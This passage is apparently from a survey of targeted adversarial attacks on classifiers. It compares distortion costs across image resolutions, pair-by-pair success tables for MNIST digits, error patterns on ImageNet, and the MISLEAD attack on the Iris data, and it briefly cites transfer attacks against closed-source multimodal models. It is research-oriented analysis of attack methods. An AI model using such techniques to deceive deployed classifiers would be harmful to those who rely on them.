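Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built their three image collections for this purpose. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes, and ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures in 10 classes, one per generator. They shrank the originals to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of features varies while the content stays the same.

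At each resolution, the researchers trained 16 classifiers per collection, combining four network designs with four treatments: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, noise removal, and adversarial training (training on attacked images as well as clean ones). The attack ran for up to 5,000 gradient steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded. The limit on how much it could change an image was set too high to take effect. The researchers then measured the mean squared error within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images. They repeated this with targeted attacks on the model that had best withstood the untargeted attack, using each class in turn as the target.

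The table gives the targeted distortion divided by the untargeted distortion, as a ratio of mean squared errors and, in brackets, as a ratio of lengths, which is the square root of the first ratio. Taking the square root works here because the figures are thresholds, not averages, and the same image is at the 90% mark by either measure.

| Collection | Target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
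|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
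| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

An attacker with full knowledge of the model needed a change about 1.5 to 2 times as large to get a chosen label as to get any wrong one, and up to 2.5 times as large for the hardest label. Even the larger changes were small. For VegSeed at 64 pixels, the typical change to a colour value (the root mean squared error) was about 7 brightness levels out of 255 for any error and 13 for a chosen one. At 400 pixels, the figures were 1.7 and 2.5.

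### Whether the gap shrinks with resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen class "remains limited" and becomes less significant as images grow. Their first evidence is that the difference between the targeted and untargeted mean squared errors falls at every step in all three collections. Between 64 and 400 pixels, it falls by a factor of 35 in VegSeed, 9 in Food-30 and 18 in ResynthDB. Most of this comes from the general fall in distortion. The untargeted error alone falls by factors of 15, 6 and 22, and the difference would have fallen by the same factors if the ratio of targeted to untargeted error had stayed constant.

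The fall also depends on the unit, because the number of features grew 39-fold. In Euclidean length, the same results look different:

| Collection | Extra length for a chosen target, 64 pixels | Extra length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The extra length grows in two of the three collections. Mean squared error is probably a better guide than length to how visible a change is, because changing every pixel by the same amount produces a longer perturbation on a larger image. Unlike the difference in either measure, the ratio of targeted to untargeted change shows whether reaching a chosen target now requires relatively less change, because the number of features cancels out.

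The average-target ratio falls from 64 to 400 pixels in VegSeed and Food-30 and rises in ResynthDB. The authors put the exceptions down to numerical fluctuations at very small distortions. That is possible. At 400 pixels, the typical untargeted change in ResynthDB was about half a brightness level, and an image file stores only whole levels, so much of a change that small might not survive being saved. (Carlini and Wagner round their altered images to whole levels and repair any attack that the rounding spoils.)

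A change of model is at least as good an explanation. The researchers attacked the most robust model at each resolution, so the ResynthDB row covers three different models. These are an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and a classifier built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, with JPEG compression in front at 400. The CLIP classifier also shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so its result is weak evidence about 400-pixel inputs. VegSeed switches from EfficientNet to ResNet50 after 64 pixels. Only Food-30 has the same design and defence at every resolution, an adversarially trained ResNet50, and its average ratio falls with each increase in resolution.

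The design and defence stay the same in six of the steps between neighbouring resolutions. The average ratio falls in five of those six, and the hardest-target ratio falls in four. This supports the paper's claim better than the first and last columns of the table do. However, the results come from a small number of networks, each trained once, and at 400 pixels the ratios show no sign of getting close to 1, the limit in the paper's theorem.

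### How much of the cost comes from the attack

Every distance in these experiments is an upper limit on the smallest change needed. An attack that succeeds with a change of length 2 doesn't rule out success with 1.5. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that different algorithms, and even different settings of one algorithm, can return different distances for the same image, so a large distance may reflect a strong model or a weak attack. They run several attacks and keep the smallest change found for each image. Some runs steer toward a particular class, but any error counts as a success, so the method tightens the upper limit only for untargeted attacks.

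Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results suggest that weak attacks overstate the targeted distance by a larger factor than the untargeted distance, and so inflate the ratio between them. The table shows the largest change to any single value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Any error | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 0.004 | 0.064 (2% succeed) | none succeed |
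| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

All three attacks look equally good at causing some error. For the hardest target, the repeated-step attack needed a change 7.5 times as large as its untargeted one, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed one only 2.5 times as large. The one-step attack almost never reached a chosen class, although Carlini and Wagner searched for a step size that would work. The differences in the second and third columns are real, but the tie in the first is partly an artefact, because 0.004 is one brightness level, the smallest change a stored image can record.

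The 2026 experiments may have the same bias. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks to keep the distortion low, but fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted ones. Any benefit from the tuning lowers only the untargeted figure and so raises the ratio. Overshooting is unlikely to be the main problem. If 0.01 is the Euclidean length of a step, as is usual for this kind of attack, the last step adds at most 0.01 to targeted changes that were between 1.7 and 8.5 long. The larger problem is probably that the attack stops at the first point it finds in the target region, which may not be the nearest. The path to a distant class can curve more, so stopping at that first point may inflate the targeted distortion more than the untargeted.

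The measured distances are also in doubt because 11 of the 12 models attacked had been adversarially trained. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares several attacks on the same networks. On ordinary models, its new attack found changes of almost the same average length as Carlini and Wagner's attack (1.00 against 1.01 on MNIST, and 0.21 for both on CIFAR-10). On an MNIST model adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel, it cut the average from 1.76 to 1.12. A single attack on such a model can therefore overestimate the distance by more than 50%.

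### JMA: looking for the cheapest way into the target region

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed JMA, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, to reduce the input change needed to reach a chosen class. Three of them also worked on the resolution experiments, which used plain gradient steps instead. JMA accounts for the fact that equal shifts in a network's outputs can require very different changes to the input. The point in the target region closest to the current outputs may therefore require a larger input change than a more distant one.

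The attack first computes the Jacobian, J, a table showing how strongly each output responds to each input feature. If the network is treated as linear near the input, the smallest change that shifts the outputs by d has a squared length of

dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

JMA then looks for the smallest shift d that makes the target's score at least as high as every other class's. This reduces to a non-negative least squares problem, a standard fitting problem in which no weight may be negative, with one weight for each rival class. The attack moves the input along a weighted sum of the directions that raise the target's score relative to each rival. A rival that doesn't limit the choice of shift gets a weight of zero.

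In the three-class example with two features, the attack starts at x = 0 and z = 0, and the scores are A = 0, B = x − 1 − z and C = 2x − 3. The target C gains on A fastest in the direction (2, 0) and on B fastest in the direction (1, 1). Adding half of each direction to the starting point gives x = 1.5 and z = 0.5, the nearest point of C's region. An attack that considered only A would have stopped at x = 1.5 and z = 0, where the label is B.

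Real networks aren't linear, so the first jump may miss. If it does, JMA takes a small step in the same direction and recalculates. Once it reaches the target, it searches back toward the original input for a smaller change that still works.

The tests of JMA covered ordinary classifiers and classifiers with error-correcting outputs. With error-correcting outputs, each class has a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and the predicted class is the one whose codeword best matches the model's outputs, so an attacker has to change many outputs at once. Each test used 200 correctly classified images with random target classes.

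| Classifier | Attack | Success | Reported distortion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary | JMA | 81% | 0.00016 | 7 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 82% | 0.00008 | 1,885 |
| Traffic signs, codewords | JMA | 98% | 0.00015 | 9 |
| | Attack designed for codewords | 93% | 0.00019 | 2,313 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 31% | 0.00011 | 1,454 |
| CIFAR-10, codewords | JMA | 100% | 0.00011 | 3 |
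| | Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 0.00016 | 340 |
| MNIST, codewords | JMA | 95% | 0.0039 | 197 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 52% | 0.0087 | 841 |

Tondi and colleagues call their distortion measure mean squared error, but their printed formula is its square root, so it is unclear which of the two their figures are. Against codeword classifiers, JMA succeeded more often than Carlini and Wagner's attack on all three image sets and needed less distortion on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. An evaluator who relied on the older attack would have concluded that the classifier could not be steered to most chosen traffic signs, although a small change was enough for nearly all of them.

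JMA also did well on a network that lists every object in a picture, where the target is a whole set of labels. When the targets were label sets found in the training data, JMA and an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on every image, and JMA's reported average distortion was about a third of the other attack's. This comparison is the cleanest because both averages include the difficult images.

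On the ordinary traffic-sign classifier, however, JMA was far faster but needed about twice the reported distortion at the same success rate. A larger step size raised its success rate to 98% but also raised the distortion to 0.00043. Tondi and colleagues explain that concentrating on the target's own score is close to optimal for ordinary classifiers, while JMA tends to change all the scores. The JMA results therefore show that weak attacks can greatly exaggerate the extra distortion a chosen target requires when the outputs are complicated, but they don't show that the ratios of 1.5 to 2 on ordinary image classifiers are exaggerated. Tondi and colleagues also ran no untargeted attacks for comparison, and a better search might reduce the distortion those need as well.

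## How success varies with the starting class and the target class

A table of success rates, with a row for each source class and a column for each target class, shows differences between pairs that are lost in an average. A row can add up to far more than 100% because each cell comes from a separate set of attacks, and different changes to the same image may each reach a different target.

In a table of success rates with starting classes as rows and target classes as columns, high rates across a row mean that the starting class is easy to leave, and high rates down a column mean that the target class is easy to produce. Comparing a cell with its reverse, such as 7 to 9 with 9 to 7, shows whether success depends on the direction of the change.

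### Ninety pairs of digits

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues made an early table of attack success for each pair of starting and target classes, using LeNet, a small network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits. Their attack is designed to change few pixels, but it turns each one it selects to full brightness. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so the attack can add to a digit but can't erase any of it.

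The attack uses a saliency map to choose which pixels to change. For each pixel it computes α, the rate at which the target's score rises as the pixel brightens, and β, the sum of the same rates for all the other classes. A pixel is useful if α is positive and β is negative, and its value in the map is α times the size of β. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack considers pixels in pairs and adds their rates. In the paper's example, one pixel has rates of 5 and 0.1 and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have rates of 4.5 and −5.9 and a value of about 26.6. The attack brightens the best pair, recalculates the map, and repeats until the network classifies the image as the target or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

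Papernot and colleagues tried to make a classifier label each of 30,000 digit images as each of the nine wrong digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. Of these 270,000 attacks, 97.1% succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The limit was close to the point at which people's accuracy dropped in an online test. Participants named about 90% of the altered digits correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, but only 71% beyond that.

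The failures clustered in certain pairs of starting and target digits. Digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to start from, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. Digits 1 and 7 were very hard to target, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. When attacks on the pairs with low success rates did succeed, they also had to change the most pixels.

### The hardness measure

A success rate depends on the pixel limit, so Papernot and colleagues combined results from several limits into one figure. The hardness of moving from source s to target t is

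H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion that goes with it. In practice, they ran the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and estimated the area under the curve from the nine points:

H(s, t) ≈ the sum of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ)/2.

Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 70% and 100%, at average distortions of 1%, 3% and 5% of the pixels. The hardness is 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 4%, or 2.2%. If every distortion were twice as large, the hardness would be 4.4%.

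The hardness measure H can fall when a pair becomes harder. If success stalls at 70% in this example, the last term disappears and H falls to 1.0%. A pair for which attacks almost never succeed would score close to zero, the same as a very easy pair. H therefore ranks pairs properly only if their success rates cover about the same range. This probably held approximately for this network, where nearly every attack succeeded, but it would not hold for the network in the next study.

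Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict how hard an attack would be before running it. Their "adversarial distance" is 1 minus the share of pixels with a non-zero value in the first saliency map, so it is high when few pixels help the attack. Its averages for each pair of starting and target classes showed a pattern similar to the hardness table.

### The same kind of attack on another network

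Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, ran a saliency-map attack on a different MNIST network, changing at most 15% of the pixels in each image. The table gives the attack's success rates, rounded to whole percentages, with source digits in rows and target digits in columns.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
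| 0 | – | 3 | 97 | 4 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 31 | 35 | 17 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 86 | 84 | 42 | 50 | 3 | 69 | 97 | 51 | 53 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 29 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 48 | – | 1 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 19 | 63 | 16 | – | 15 | 1 | 77 | 39 | 17 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 8 | 59 | 3 | – | 4 | 22 | 48 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 82 | 22 | 62 | 38 | – | 18 | 63 | 12 | 35 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 64 | 56 | 3 | 13 | 0 | – | 32 | 21 | 21 |
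| 8 | 0 | 9 | 86 | 58 | 7 | 32 | 2 | 11 | – | 2 | 23 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 61 | 76 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 83 | – | 40 |
| Average for the target | 1 | 10 | 66 | 45 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 39 | 48 | 16 | 26 |

(The paper prints 12% as the average for source 5, but the nine figures in that row average 20%.)

The attack's average success rate across the 90 pairs of source and target classes is about 26%. The average is about 73% for the easiest target from each source and about 1% for the hardest. On this network, an attacker who accepts any error would therefore succeed at least 73% of the time, which is at least 2.8 times the average rate for a specific target.

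Some of the failed attacks must also have caused a different error. Wei and colleagues followed one attack from 1 to 8 step by step, and it showed the class-in-between problem on a real network. The network still classified the image as 1 after eight steps, then as 4 after the ninth and 8 after the tenth. If the attack had reached its pixel limit one step earlier, it would have missed its target but still caused an error.

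The attack's success on a pair of digits depends heavily on which one it starts from. It turned 94.4% of 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of 7s into 9s, and 97.0% of 0s into 2s but only 0.1% of 2s into 0s. Across the 45 pairs of digits, the success rates for the two directions differ by 39 percentage points on average, and by at least 50 points in 16 pairs.

The target class matters just as much when the starting class is fixed. The attack succeeded 97.0% of the time from class 1 to class 8, changing 2.9% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 0.1% of the time from class 1 to class 0 and nearly always used up its limit.

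One-step attacks also failed to reach some target classes. Wei and colleagues took one image of a 1 and tried gradient-sign steps from 0.1 to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. The smallest step changed the prediction to 8, and larger ones changed it to 7, 2 and 3. None of these steps produced a prediction of 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9. An attack that repeated small steps also failed to turn the prediction to 0 for any of the 1,135 test images of a 1.

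The targets in these failed attacks may still have been reachable. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack reached every target on their own MNIST network, though it had no fixed limit on the size of the change.

### Same digits, different difficulties

The two saliency-map studies agree on some digits and contradict each other on others:

| | Papernot and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
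| Easy to leave | 1, 7, 9 | 1, 6, 9 |
| Hard to leave | 0, 2, 8 | 2, 3 |
| Easy to produce | 0, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 8 |
| Hard to produce | 1, 7 | 0, 1, 6 |

The results differ most for digit 0, which was an easy target on Papernot and colleagues' network and the hardest on Wei and colleagues'. The overall success rates also differ widely, at 97% and 26% respectively, although the pixel limits were almost the same. Neither paper isolates the cause, but the networks differ, and the attacks may differ in whether they use probabilities or the scores before softmax. Papernot and colleagues computed rates of change from the scores, because the probabilities gave extreme values that guided the attack badly. Wei and colleagues treat the two as equivalent for this purpose. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions suggests that they are not, especially for difficult targets.

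The experiments in which Wei and colleagues changed one thing at a time are better evidence. After one pass through the training data, the easiest target was class 8. After ten passes the easiest were 2, 3 and 8, and after thirty they were 2, 4 and 5. The attack reached 4 and 5 only 20% of the time in the main table, but they became easy targets when the same network trained for longer. Halving or doubling the number of features in the first four layers also changed which targets were easiest, though less.

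Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found the same sensitivity in a different kind of model. Their support vector machines scored an input by its closeness to stored training examples, and a setting called γ controlled how quickly each example's influence faded with distance. In a model that distinguished only 5s from 7s, the attack turned 91% of 7s into 5s and 71% of 5s into 7s when γ was 0.05. Raising γ to 0.1 lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point but reversed which direction was harder, with 16% of 7s becoming 5s and 42% of 5s becoming 7s.

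In another of their two-class models, the attack turned every 1 into a 2 but only 17% of 2s into 1s. This shows that a strong asymmetry can arise without a third class between the source and the target. Attacks on these models often fail because the gradient nearly vanishes in the gaps between the stored examples, so the success rate partly measures how often the attack gets stuck.

Han and Rubinstein also attacked a ten-class model, by lowering the ratio of the top class's score to the target's score. Digit 0 was a very hard target, and much of the difficulty came from this formula. The score for 0 was always negative, so the attack could lower the ratio by raising the top score, which is the opposite of what it needed to do. More than half of the few successes had started from a 6, so the researchers tried turning every image into a 6 first and then into a 0, which doubled the success rate.

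How hard it is to move an input from one class to another depends on the model and the attack as well as on the two classes. A defender therefore can't assume that a target class that was hard to reach on one network will be hard to reach on another, or even on the same network after more training.

Few pair-by-pair tables were published in 2025 and 2026, and one of them, for radio signals, belongs with the trials on recognition systems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues computed results for every pair in their three image collections, 1,170 pairs at each resolution, but omitted the tables for lack of space. They report that no pair was practically unattainable for their attack, which had no effective limit on the size of the change. This supports the view that near-zero success rates such as those in Wei and colleagues' table come mostly from the size limit and the search method.

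### Why some pairs are harder

Resemblance between classes doesn't fully explain which targeted attacks succeed. Wei and colleagues suggest that 5 and 6, and 7 and 9, are easy to confuse because they look alike, and point to the high success rates from 6 to 5 and from 9 to 7. But resemblance is the same in both directions, and the attack succeeded more than four times as often from 9 to 7 as from 7 to 9. It also turned 6s into 2s, 8s and 4s more often than into 5s. A person would expect 9 to 7 to be the harder direction, because the natural way to make that change is to erase part of the loop, which this attack can't do.

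Recent evidence that resemblance between the source and target helps an attack succeed is weak but consistent. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) covers attacks on 12 models that take both pictures and text. Each attack tried to make a model mistake one picture for another. On all 12 models, the source and target pictures were more similar, as measured with CLIP, in the successful attacks than in the failed ones. The differences were small, and the pictures were compared only after the attacks, so the comparison can't show that choosing a more similar target would raise the success rate.

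Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during each attack and found that the attack had to change more pixels to leave the source class for hard pairs than for easy ones. Once an image had left the source class, reaching the target took about as many further pixel changes for both. They link this to the network classifying some digits more confidently than others.

Confidence can explain why success varies between starting classes, but not why it varies between targets for the same starting class. The network is equally confident about an image of a 1 whether the attacker is aiming at 8 or at 0, yet Wei and colleagues' success rates for those two targets were 97.0% and 0.1%. The difficulty of moving an image out of its starting class can still depend on the target, because the saliency map is used to choose pixels that raise the target's score and lower the combined score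 of all other classes, with no special weight on the starting class. For some targets, the chosen pixels may hardly lower the starting class's score.

Differences in the size of decision regions might explain why success varies with both the starting class and the target class, since a label that covers more of the input space should be easier to reach and harder to leave. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this explanation, because its extra radius grows as the target region shrinks, but its guarantees are too loose to predict much about real images.

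The digit tables fit this idea fairly well. On Papernot and colleagues' network, 0 and 8 were hard starting classes and easy targets, and 1 and 7 were the reverse, although 9 was easy both ways. In Wei and colleagues' table, the correlation between a digit's source average and its target average is −0.72, partly because each digit's own column is missing from its row. Correcting for that leaves about −0.57, which is suggestive but not strong evidence with only ten digits. Neither study measured the size of the regions, and a network whose scores are biased toward certain labels would produce the same pattern.

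Success also depends on how the attack can change pixels. In both studies, the attack easily got a 1 classified as another digit but had difficulty getting other digits classified as a 1. This may reflect the attack more than the networks, because the attack could only add white pixels and a 1 has the fewest strokes of any digit. When Papernot and colleagues made the attack darken pixels instead, its overall success rate fell to 64.7%.

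Finally, some labels may depend on features that a small change can't imitate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports an attack that produced the label "bicycle" on 95.3% of attempts against one network but "road" on only 14.6%, and attributes the difficulty to colours and other broad features of the image. "Road" was also the hardest of the five listed targets on all five networks tested, as one would expect if the cause lay in the class itself. But all of these results came from the same attack method, and the explanation remains untested. A change also doesn't always have to look like the target class to work. When Papernot and colleagues ran their attack on a blank image, the patterns for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like those digits, yet 8 and 9 were also easy targets.

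### Where untargeted errors land

Even when an attacker accepts any error, some wrong labels are more likely than others. Wei and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack, a single gradient-sign step of 0.2. The model then labeled 69% of 0s as 5, 57% of 4s as 8 and 52% of 1s as 8. With each source digit weighted equally, the labels 2, 5 and 8 accounted for 73% of all errors, and 6 for just over 1%.

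The wrong label that a single-step attack produces most often is a poor guide to which target is easiest for another attack. It matches the easiest target in Wei and colleagues' saliency-map table for only one of the ten source digits, the 1. The single step caused 34% of 2s to be classified as 5 without targeting that label, but the saliency-map attack succeeded on only 0.3% of 2s when it targeted 5. The single step changes many pixels a little, whereas the saliency-map attack changes a few pixels completely. However, 0 and 6 were rare results of the single step and also the hardest targets for the saliency-map attack, which suggests that the network itself seldom gives those labels to altered images.

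The size of the step also affects the predicted label. Wei and colleagues added the same noise pattern to an image of a 1 at three strengths. The network classified the image as a 1 at a strength of 0.05, a 7 at 0.1, and an 8 at 0.2, so an attacker who wanted a 7 could have missed it by adding too much noise.

On ImageNet, errors tend to stay close to the original class. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, altered photographs to fool one network and studied those that another network then mislabelled. About 71% of the wrong labels were already among the top five predictions for the unaltered photograph. One of those five is the correct label, so four of the 999 wrong classes received most of the errors. Many errors also stayed within a group of related classes:

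| Group of the original photograph | Classes in the group | Errors that stay in the group | Expected if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Reptiles | 36 | 62.8% | 3.5% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Resemblance clearly matters more here than for the digits, probably because ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, such as 130 kinds of canine. These errors occurred on a second network, and errors on the attacked network might be spread differently. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. An untargeted success rate counts both equally, so it can greatly overstate how often an attack causes a harmful error.

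Many errors can also fall on a single label that has little to do with the original picture. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, altered ImageNet photographs with a small filter that adjusts each pixel according to its immediate neighbours. At one filter strength, 39.1% of the errors were predictions of "window screen", perhaps because the filter exaggerates fine texture until it looks like mesh. At other strengths, a different label was the most common.

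## Targeted evasion measured on the Iris flowers

The Iris data have only three classes and four features, so calculating the distance from a flower to each wrong label takes little arithmetic. A reader can therefore check by hand why one pair of classes is harder than another, which nobody can do with 784 pixels and ten digits.

### Three species in order of petal size

The data describe 150 irises, 50 each of the species setosa, versicolor and virginica. The measurements are the length and width, in centimetres, of each flower's sepals (the outer leaves that enclose the bud) and petals. The botanist Edgar Anderson collected them, and the statistician Ronald Fisher (1936) published them in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*. They are now a standard beginner's exercise in classification. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page, a common source for the data,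 calls the task "exceedingly simple". It also lists errors in two of the setosa rows, which are too small to affect an attack.

The averages for each species are as follows.

| Species | Class number | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 0 | 5.01 | 3.43 | 1.46 | 0.25 |
| Versicolor | 1 | 5.94 | 2.77 | 4.26 | 1.33 |
| Virginica | 2 | 6.59 | 2.97 | 5.55 | 2.03 |

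Versicolor lies between setosa and virginica in petal size, like the middle class in the earlier example on a line, but it is much closer to virginica. A linear boundary perfectly separates setosa from the other two species, which overlap with each other.

Attacks on such tables usually rescale every feature so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. According to a description of the data hosted by Temple University, petal length runs from 1.0 to 6.9 cm and petal width from 0.1 to 2.5 cm. A perturbation budget of 0.3 therefore allows petal length to change by 1.8 cm, which is more than the average length of a setosa petal. These changes are large compared with the one or two brightness levels that can fool an image classifier.

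### How MISLEAD changes a flower

*MISLEAD* (Khazanchi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) attacked five kinds of classifier trained on the Iris data. Two were support vector machines, one linear and one with an RBF kernel, which scores a flower by its closeness to stored training examples. The others were a decision tree, XGBoost (which adds up the results of many small trees) and logistic regression, which turns linear scores into probabilities. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. MISLEAD instead uses the model's predictions to estimate which features matter.

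It does this with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in a class's score when the model is given that feature's value, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose that a model gives virginica a probability of 0.33 with no information about a flower, 0.70 with only petal length, 0.80 with only petal width, and 0.95 with both. Petal length adds 0.37 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its value is 0.26. Petal width adds 0.47 or 0.25, so its value is 0.36. The two values sum to 0.62, the full rise from 0.33 to 0.95. With three classes, each feature has a separate value for each class, so an attacker can tell whether a feature favours versicolor or only counts against setosa.

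MISLEAD then turns these values into directions. It sorts each measurement into low, medium or high, using two thresholds that the paper doesn't specify. For each class and feature, it counts how often each category has a positive, neutral or negative Shapley value, and keeps the most frequent of the three. If high petal length has a positive value for virginica in 40 flowers and a negative value in 3, high petal length counts as favouring virginica.

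MISLEAD stores directions for each of the six ways to change a prediction from one species to another. A category becomes a direction if it favours the target without favouring the source, or if it counts against the source without counting against the target. In the Iris data, small petals favour setosa, medium ones versicolor and large ones virginica, while the sepals hardly matter, so the attack mostly shrinks or enlarges the petals.

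MISLEAD alters a flower one feature at a time, in order. It moves each feature toward the category in the table by at most the budget ε, keeps the result between 0 and 1, and skips any feature already in that category. The model classifies the flower after each change. If the label is the target, MISLEAD keeps the altered flower if it is closer to the original than any earlier success. Each change stays in place, so once petal length has changed, the attack never tests a change to petal width alone.

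A binary search then looks for the smallest budget that works. It starts with the range from 0 to 0.5 and tries the midpoint, 0.25. After a success it should continue in the lower half, and after a failure in the upper half, until the range is very narrow.

The printed algorithm has a mistake in this step. It chooses which half to search based on whether any earlier budget has produced a successful flower, and it never resets that record. Suppose a flower needs a budget of 0.33. The search fails at 0.25 and succeeds at 0.375. It then fails at 0.3125, but because of the earlier success it moves down instead of up, and never tries anything between 0.3125 and 0.375. It reports 0.375 as the optimal budget. In the worst case, the reported value is nearly twice the budget the same attack needs. If the authors' program follows the printed steps, its minimum budgets are too high. The success rates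 below need not be affected, because they use a fixed budget and require no search.

Khazanchi and colleagues call the attack fully black-box because it uses only the model's predictions. But they compute Shapley values for every sample in the dataset, which requires many predictions and a representative set of flowers. An attacker with a single flower and a few queries could not build the table of directions.

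### Success for each target species

The table gives the share of flowers that MISLEAD turned into the chosen species at four budgets.

| Classifier | Target | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (RBF) | Setosa | 31% | 62% | 94% | 100% |
| | Versicolor | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Virginica | 33% | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | Setosa | 31% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
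| | Versicolor | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Virginica | 28% | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| XGBoost | Setosa | 31% | 37% | 69% | 93% |
| | Versicolor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Virginica | 29% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Decision tree | Setosa | 31% | 37% | 69% | 94% |
| | Versicolor | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Virginica | 29% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Logistic regression | Setosa | 40% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
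| | Versicolor | 33% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| | Virginica | 11% | 16% | 28% | 61% |

At a budget of 0.4, an attacker could make every classifier label at least 95% of the other flowers as versicolor. Reaching similar rates for setosa took a budget of 0.5 or 0.6, and the rate for virginica never exceeded 61%. Success rates mostly varied more between targets on one classifier than between classifiers for one target. At a budget of 0.5, for example, the rate on the decision tree ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the target, while the rate for virginica ranged only from 28% to 40% across the five classifiers.

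Logistic regression was the exception at the smallest budget, where setosa was slightly easier to reach than versicolor. The paper doesn't explain this. Logistic regression combines all four measurements, so when the attack changed only the petal measurements, the unchanged sepal measurements may have kept some flowers from reaching the target class.

The denominator problem that can inflate targeted success doesn't affect these rates. In a separate table with a smaller budget of 0.2, the rate for setosa is only 3%, so the authors can't have counted setosas as successes for their own species. They didn't count them as failures either, because the rate is 100% at larger budgets.

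The main results table labels its columns only "Class", which could mean either the starting species or the target. Khazanchi and colleagues call the columns targets only when introducing a later table that compares MISLEAD with other attacks. That table repeats nearly all of the earlier figures for the support vector machine, so the columns must mean the same thing in both.

The two tables disagree only on virginica at a budget of 0.3, where the success rate is 33% in the first and 40% in the second. The second table also gives 40% at a budget of 0.2. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, and an attacker aiming for the largest petals can hardly overshoot, so raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 shouldn't lower the success rate from 40% to 33%. Either one figure is a mistake or the tables come from different runs.

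### What the petal measurements predict

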